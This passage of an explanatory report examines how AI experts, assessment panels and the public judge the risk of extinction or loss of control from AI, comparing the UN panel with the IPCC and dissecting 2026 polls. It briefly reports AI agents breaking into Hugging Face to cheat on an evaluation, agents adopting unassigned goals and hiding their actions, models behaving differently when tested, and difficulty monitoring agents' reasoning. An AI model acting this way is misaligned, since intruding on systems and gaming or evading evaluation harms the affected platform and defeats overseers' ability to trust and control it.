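So far the panel has published a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, and a shorter brief in September. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) represents a "broad consensus", but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A member can therefore disagree with a finding without readers knowing which member or which finding.

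On control, the panel was most definite about what scientists can't yet do. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. It also warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel quoted the median forecast from a large survey of experts for economic growth, but gave no such number for loss of control.

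The UN panel's September brief examined the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that the agents had pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the evaluation.

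The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat uncertainty about the risk as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A sceptic and a concerned researcher could both accept this position because it leaves the probability open.

The two bodies also use "loss of control" differently. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The UN panel defines it as a situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The second definition could cover an agent that engineers cannot control for a weekend but then shut down. An official who reads in both reports that loss of control is a serious concern might wrongly assume that the experts mean the same event.

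Panel members sometimes speak more freely outside the agreed text. When the preliminary report came out, Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high. In September, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, and replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. All estimates of extinction risk are extrapolations of this kind.

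Experts can agree more easily on what to study than on how large the risk is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, and a researcher who thinks the risk is tiny could support that as readily as one who thinks it is large.

### What climate scientists have

The usual model for these panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations' weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Its authors review published research rather than doing new research, and their 2021 report on the physical science of climate change cited more than 14,000 works. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can reject any change that the underlying chapters don't support. The procedure is laborious, but it makes the findings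 hard for a government to disown later.

IPCC authors also follow rules for expressing uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. When they have enough evidence, they can add a likelihood term with a fixed numerical meaning. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%, though readers don't always understand the terms this way.

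The fixed terms let readers follow a consensus as it forms. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. In 2001 it called human activity the "likely" main cause of recent warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 it considered human influence on warming "unequivocal".

Applying the same scale to AI would produce much less informative sentences. Here are four of the estimates from earlier sections, with the narrowest IPCC term that fits each:

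| Estimate | Median | IPCC term | Meaning of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| AI experts, 2022: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

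The four estimates are for different outcomes, but all of them fit the broadest term, "unlikely". A panel could therefore get nearly everyone to accept that word, but it would hide a more than sixtyfold difference between the estimates. The IPCC would probably not use it here, because it generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with rare disasters. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise, but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse. It had low confidence in that figure. The UN's AI panel neither predicts nor dismisses a severe loss of control, so its position is closer to this warning than to the IPCC's main findings.

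The IPCC reached its main findings with the help of several things that AI researchers lack, including a settled theory. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the resulting warming in 1896. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that even developers often struggle to predict how models gain new abilities.

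Climate scientists also agree on what to measure. A degree of warming means the same in 1950 and 2020, but tests of AI become less useful as models improve. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and a test that nearly every model passes can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when scientists measure glaciers.

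Because its subject changes slowly, the IPCC can also spend five years or more on an assessment without its main findings going out of date. AI is changing faster. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. The evaluator METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

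Finally, anyone can check most of the evidence on climate, such as records from weather stations, satellites and ice cores. But private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the UN panel's figures, and often keep their most capable systems to themselves. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a more capable system that OpenAI had not yet released.

### Evidence that companies control

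The UN panel found that governments mostly see the test results that AI companies choose to share, and that the companies largely design the tests themselves. It concluded that without the kind of independent testing that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Employees could fill some of the gap, but they may risk their jobs by speaking out. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

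A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had cooperated with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been its main technical contact. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

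Balesni thought OpenAI was implying a leak of its intellectual property, and denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

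OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups.

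OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the three did, and companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In both accounts, the company decided whether researchers who worked with outside safety groups had handled information acceptably. Whichever is right, other employees may now share less with outside evaluators, whose findings the assessment panels rely on.

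Before the dismissal, Balesni had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. If the dismissal leads colleagues with similar views to keep quiet, petitions will undercount them, though anonymous surveys should do so less.

### Slow, softened or chosen by governments

Critics often complain that assessment panels are too slow, and an annual report on AI is certainly out of date for much of the year. In response, the International AI Safety Report issued two shorter updates in late 2025, between its first and second editions. The UN panel published an unedited version of its brief on the July break-in about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Short updates work well for single events, but they don't help much with questions such as the probability of extinction, because little decisive evidence on them appears from month to month.

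A second complaint is that government-sponsored reports will avoid anything that offends. Neither AI body recommends particular policies, and "broad consensus" tends to favour statements to which few members object. But both bodies' writers had full discretion over the content, and no government had to approve it. The UN panel wrote bluntly in its September announcement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

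That freedom makes the AI reports easier for governments to ignore than the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a researcher who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that the bodies that write such reports depend on a fragile balance between giving governments assessments that take account of political realities and giving scientists the freedom from political influence they need to be credible. The United States, which hosts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters, voted against the UN panel's appointment.

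Governments also choose who serves. The UN panel's 40 members come from every region, with two each from the United States and China, and serve in a personal capacity. Some are experts in subjects such as children's rights or languages, which suits the panel's mandate to cover health, jobs and human rights as well as catastrophe. Many may know little about how AI might escape control, so the panel's agreement on that risk is not agreement among 40 specialists in it. But a panel made up entirely of AI safety specialists would have the selection problem that makes the summit's 25% hard to interpret.

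The texts are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the reliance on developers' goodwill and the danger that clear evidence will come too late to act on. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and few people are as well qualified as Bengio to lead such work. But a government that treated the two statements and two reports as four independent confirmations would be counting some of the same people and evidence more than once.

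## What does the public believe, and where does it part from the experts?

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI might wipe out humanity, four pollsters questioned Americans within fifteen days. All four found widespread worry, but the share who wanted to hold AI back depended heavily on the question. In one poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

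### Four polls in fifteen days

The London firm Public First conducted the first poll for Politico. Of its respondents, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The next two polls appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report. The last is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

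| Pollster | September dates | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| CBS and YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Companies' efforts to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry they haven't gone far enough |
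| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 | 1,202 | Future AI systems threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The two 73% figures measure different things. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment but no deaths could be counted in the Reuters figure and not in Quinnipiac's.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe, so Politico's 63% can't be compared with the researchers' median of 5% or 10%. The right word for a risk depends on what is at stake. Most people would call a 5% chance of rain negligible but a 5% chance of their plane crashing enormous. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably have described the risk to Public First as moderate, or even significant. The public may well give higher probabilities than researchers do, but we can't tell from this question.

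Politico's article, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, summarised the result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That isn't quite what respondents said, because anyone who sees a small risk also thinks AI could destroy humanity. The share who think it possible is presumably higher than 63%, and the share who think it likely is lower.

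The 17% who chose "almost certain" are harder to interpret. Taken literally, their answer means that about one American adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity. Some probably do, though they may have centuries in mind, since the reported question had no deadline. Others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they were alarmed or disliked AI. One poll can't separate the two groups, but answers to less direct questions give a clue by showing how people act on the belief.

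Quinnipiac asked about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. It found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is ten points higher than Politico's 63%. That difference is too big to be chance, but the wording alone could explain it, so it isn't evidence that Americans grew more worried in the ten days between the polls.

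Most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS and YouGov also found more worry about human misuse, but most people in their poll worried about AI acting on its own as well. Quinnipiac's 33% therefore leaves out people who worry about autonomous AI but worry more about human misuse. UCL's question about researchers' single greatest worry has the same limitation. Researchers also put malicious use and misuse well ahead of existential risk.

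### Pause, slow or stop

Pollsters also asked what AI companies should do. When Politico offered two positions, 48% chose the view that AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said developers should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Another 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55% said good and 13% said bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until safety can be evaluated. CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

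A person who wants AI companies to slow down but not halt would be counted differently in three polls. In the Reuters poll, they would say that slowing down would be good. In Quinnipiac's, they would choose "slow down" and so not be among the 30% who want to stop. Politico's poll has no matching option, so they would have to choose a pause, continuing, or "don't know". A newspaper could therefore use the same opinion as evidence for a pause, as evidence against a stop, or not use it.

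The results agree more closely after allowing for this. Among people who took a side in the Reuters poll, 81% favoured slowing down, close to the 77% who chose either slowing or stopping in Quinnipiac's. Politico's equivalent is lower, at 61%, probably because its question described a full pause and reminded people of the benefits they would give up. CBS's finding that few people want to stop AI is also fairly consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, since Quinnipiac's "stop" was only temporary. Someone who rejects a ban might accept a halt that lasts until the systems have been tested.

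Other pollsters have found much more support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured one in the summer of 2025 and 16% opposed it. The question began "Some experts have proposed", and the pause applied only to AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. In 2023 YouGov found 69% in favour and 13% against after telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause and citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Both questions attributed the proposal to people who sound well informed, and neither mentioned a downside, so the difference between these results and the 48% figure is not evidence that support for a pause has been falling.

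Campaign groups' figures need the same care. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, reported from its own poll that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That figure combines two quite different policies. The institute separates them for AI at the level of human experts, which 17% wanted never to exist and 40% wanted halted until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible. Outright rejection of AI also seems to be a minority position in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), where 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. But only 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

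Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow, while 16% were not sure. In October, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which the figures were 64%, 27% and 8%, leaving almost nobody undecided. The share answering "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, so people without a firm opinion seem to have chosen "about right" or "too slow" when they had to pick an answer. However, events in the eight months between the polls may have offset some of the effect.

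The September polls by Reuters and Quinnipiac differ in the same way. In the Reuters poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while half were unsure or didn't answer. In Quinnipiac's, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives and 34% more good than harm. Quinnipiac found more pessimists and more than three times as many optimists. Part of the difference may be that Reuters asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, since people can enjoy using a chatbot and still think it is bad for society.

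People answer differently when a question includes a trade-off. In the Reuters poll, respondents had to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of other countries; 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, respondents rated each goal separately. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Many people evidently want both, which a forced choice does not show.

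Political allegiance affects what people want done about AI more than how much they fear it. In Politico's poll, 17% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. About 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Harris's saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. Support for a pause was 44% among Trump's voters and 58% among Harris's, a gap of 14 points. The AP-NORC poll found that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast.

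### What people name without a prompt

All of these questions prompted respondents to think about the danger. To find out how many people think of it themselves, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them options to choose from. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, researchers checked its work, and the team weighted the results to match the British population.

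Respondents named climate change most often, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. Only 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, had earlier asked a similar question and found that 7% of people in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named AI.

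In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of British respondents ticked AI on a list of dangers from which they could choose up to three. In a later survey that asked people to name dangers without a list, 9% named AI. The true effect of the list is probably bigger than this gap, because most people in YouGov's poll seem to have ticked only two items, while nearly everyone in the open survey named three. Naming more dangers should have raised the figure for each one, and the figures did rise for climate change (from 38% to 58%), pandemics (29% to 37%) and cosmic events (20% to 25%). If AI had risen in proportion to pandemics, about 22% would have named it.

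Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. The idea of extinction by AI may not occur to people until somebody raises it, though they then find it plausible. Or it may occur to them, but they are afraid of looking silly until seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. In either case, the open question would be a misleading measure of what people believe. The 9% also leaves out anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but ranks it as the fourth most likely cause, and it may include people who think the chance is one in a million. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

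*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on an early summer 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% ranked AI among their top two political issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Most of the 6% who prioritized AI therefore did not expect it to wipe out humanity, and were presumably thinking of something nearer, such as jobs.

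The figures don't fully support Jain's title. A voter who has to choose two issues may care a great deal about a third. Voters may also name problems they want their representatives to deal with this year, such as prices, and doubt that any politician can do much about superintelligence. Still, if more than a quarter of voters had firmly believed that AI would probably kill them and their children, more of them would surely have ranked it near the top. Many who answered "likely" must have held that opinion loosely, and the same is probably true of many of Politico's 17%.

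Jain's poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the public warnings from Anthropic staff. By 20 September, 69% of respondents to the Reuters poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. More people might therefore name AI unprompted today, but the September figures come from prompted questions, so they can't show this.

### Other countries

Most polling about AI and extinction comes from the United States and Britain, so a global picture has to rely on broader questions about AI. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares along with Italy's, compared with only 16%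 of South Koreans. Polls of Americans therefore probably overstate how worried the world's public is.

People in different countries also differ in how confident they are that their governments can regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. The share confident in their government's ability to regulate it was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. These figures are almost four years old, and people in China may be careful about criticising their government to a pollster. But the pattern suggests that people can share support for regulation and still have very different expectations of it.

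### The public and the experts, question by question

Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI don't clearly show whether the public is more or less worried than the experts. Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% among Americans, higher than the 5% to 10% that AI Impacts got from researchers. But the college graduates whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in 2022 gave 2%, slightly less than the 3% from its tournament's AI experts, and when the institute asked the graduates for odds, their estimate fell almost to zero.

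Other questions give steadier results, and the direction of the gap changes with the subject:

| Question | Experts | Public | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks | 87% | 57% | Public |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Public |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | 39% | 64% | Public |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | Nearly equal |
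| Top three harms from a list | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three | Neither |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 (median probability) | 62% | 35% | Experts |

The first row and the row on harms come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who in 2024 asked AI researchers questions from a 2023 survey of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. The team warns against reading the comparison too precisely because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, though researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest. People with careers in AI also have an obvious reason to think well of it.

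The two groups' rankings of harms diverged only from fourth place, where the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues find this convergence surprising. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups chose from a list written by the public survey's designers and might have agreed less if each had drawn up its own.

A survey by Bao and others, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, supports the idea more strongly. It used a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers, and applied it to 2,352 scientists who work on AI and to a sample of the public:

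| Attitude to AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and low benefits, and "positive" means the reverse, the rows can be added to give the share of each group that sees high risks and the share that sees high benefits. About 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see high risks, while about 62% of scientists and only 26% of the public see high benefits. On this reading, the public is about as likely as scientists to think AI dangerous but much less likely to think it worth the danger.

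The three middle rows of the first table come from Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences in 2024. The experts were 39 points more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country, one of the largest gaps in any of these comparisons. Yet the two groups held almost the same opinion of AI companies, and O'Donovan and colleagues note that both wanted more regulation.

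The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, is the only one in which experts expect more harm than the public does. The superforecasters' median was higher still, at 70%, although superforecasters have given some of the lowest estimates of extinction from AI. So the answer here has little to do with a person's general level of alarm. The event has a low threshold, and the experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They gave it an even chance of happening by 2035, if it happened at all. A member of the public who pictured a robot uprising when reading the question would understandably give a lower number.

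### Ignorance, distrust or few benefits

The evidence on AI fits badly with a common explanation from scientists and officials, that people mistrust a technology because they don't understand it. If that were right, people who know more about AI should worry less, but in Field's survey of AI experts, those who knew more about AI safety were more worried. On the 2050 question, the public was less worried than the experts. Ignorance might explain that gap, but then informing people would make them more worried.

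The idea is hard to test among the public because pollsters usually have to rely on how much people use AI or how well they think they understand it. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, and one of them, Ognyanova, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Rutgers, 2026). Heavy users who feel relaxed about AI may therefore be no better informed than nervous people who avoid it.

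Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% think rules the industry drafts for itself mainly serve the companies, while 9% think they mainly serve the public. This helps explain why 89% in the same survey wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment.

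Distrust of AI companies can't explain why the public is gloomier than the experts, because the experts share it. In Pew's survey, the two groups' levels of distrust were four points apart, and most computational linguists in universities also think private firms have too much influence on their field. Distrust also doesn't make people dismiss the companies' warnings. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People may find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

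A better explanation for the gap is that experts get more out of AI. In Pew's survey, 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. AI gives researchers salaries, interesting problems and tools that speed up their work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expects convoys of self-driving trucks to run day and night on the road he drives. The researchers and Theusch could all be right about their own lives. This explanation also fits Bao's results, in which the groups differed over benefits but hardly at all over risks.

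If using AI were enough to make people like it, young people should be the most optimistic, but the evidence on them conflicts. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the generation born between 1997 and 2008 was the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting AI to reduce them, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Younger Americans also reported the most familiarity with AI tools. Yet in May a CBS News (2026) poll with YouGov found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job losses, and CBS News thought familiarity might be the reason. Age is a poor stand-in for exposure to AI, because young people use it more but are also looking for the junior jobs they fear it will replace, so they see more of both its benefits and its drawbacks.

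### How bad people think extinction would be

People's values may also affect how much priority they give to the danger. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers wanted to know which step participants considered worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised an earlier version of the puzzle, thought the second step was much worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

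Most participants disagreed. In the first experiment, only about 23% thought the second step was worse. Anyone who counts only people alive today should agree with the majority, because in a world of 8 billion the first step kills 6.4 billion people, four times as many as the second. But about half of the participants thought the second step was worse when they were reminded of the long-term consequences, and about 77% did when they read that survivors would go on to build a far better world than today's.

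These results help explain why a person might worry no more about extinction than about a terrible pandemic or a nuclear war. They do much less to explain why people who call extinction likely put other political issues first, because the deaths of people alive today would alone outweigh any other issue. The participants also agreed that humanity should try to prevent its extinction. The results don't distinguish the public from AI researchers either, since most researchers named a worry other than extinction when UCL asked them for one. They may do more to explain how both groups differ from existential risk specialists, many of whom take future generations into account.

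Voters could also rank AI low because they feel powerless over it. Theusch mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

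## Does hearing what experts think change public opinion?

Few people can check whether advanced AI might escape human control, so it makes sense for them to rely on experts. Psychologists have studied how far people rely on experts about climate change, mostly by telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. The message greatly changes what people believe about scientists' views, slightly changes what they believe about the climate, and barely changes what they want done about it. There is much less evidence on how expert opinion affects people's views of AI, and it would be false to tell them that experts almost all agree about its dangers.

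### The gateway belief model

Consensus messaging means telling the public what share of experts agree on a claim, in order to change beliefs. Its supporters explain its effect with the gateway belief model, which has three steps:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many experts agree.
2. The higher estimate strengthens the person's own beliefs, in this case that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying.
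3. Those beliefs increase the person's support for action.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on 0-to-100 scales before and after the experiment. Ten of the eleven groups saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and the other read unrelated news. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points.

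The effect shrinks at each later step. In the team's statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it. Carried through all the steps, a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement raises those two beliefs by about 1.5 and 1.9 points, worry by 1.3 points and support for action by half a point. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a campaign would do more by repeating the message through many trusted people, but their experiment used a single message.

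The legal scholar Dan Kahan thought even these small effects were unproven. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (Kahan, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that people who had read about a Star Wars cartoon also became more convinced that climate change was happening. Their median answer afterwards was 86, the same as for people who had seen the message. The two groups' average support for action differed by 2.5 points, which chance could easily explain.

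The original team replied that the right comparison is how much each person's answers changed, and pointed to a larger experiment in which the message affected every step. The 2015 data could hardly have settled the matter, because the control group had only about 100 people. A difference in support for action would have had to reach roughly 4.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, about nine times what the model implies.

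### Larger tests

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) had 10,527 participants, enough to detect small effects. It randomly assigned them to an unrelated message, the usual 97% message, or a longer version adding that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. Beforehand, participants underestimated the 97% figure by an average of 12 percentage points.

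The table gives the results for the usual message. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. The last column converts *d* to the share of message readers who would score above the control group's average if answers followed a bell curve. A share of 50% would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Cohen's *d* | Readers above the control average |
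|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The longer message did no better. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people already had a fairly accurate idea of how many experts agreed there was a crisis, or that 88% was too low to persuade them. Their participants were volunteers, and 68% had a university degree, so the results may not hold for whole populations.

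Kahan's broader theory is that people accept evidence about expert opinion more readily when it suits the group they belong to. If so, consensus messages should divide people further. Kahan cites two experiments in which the message backfired, one among Americans with strong free-market views and the other among politically sophisticated Republicans. But Rode et al. (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found little evidence of backfire. The messages had a small average effect, 0.09 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*, which did not differ significantly by party.

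In the 27-country test, right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did. They had started with lower estimates, so they had more room to raise them. Distrust didn't stop people from learning what scientists think, but the result doesn't show that they came to agree with the scientists.

The small effects may also fade. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov that Kahan cites, Americans became more convinced that humans cause climate change right after reading the message, but six months later their answers no longer differed significantly from their original ones. In the vaccination studies in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by about ten points, but the researchers found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

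### What would a truthful message about AI say?

Climate communicators can tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, a share most people underestimate. Experts have no comparable consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe. In AI Impacts' latest survey, even the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

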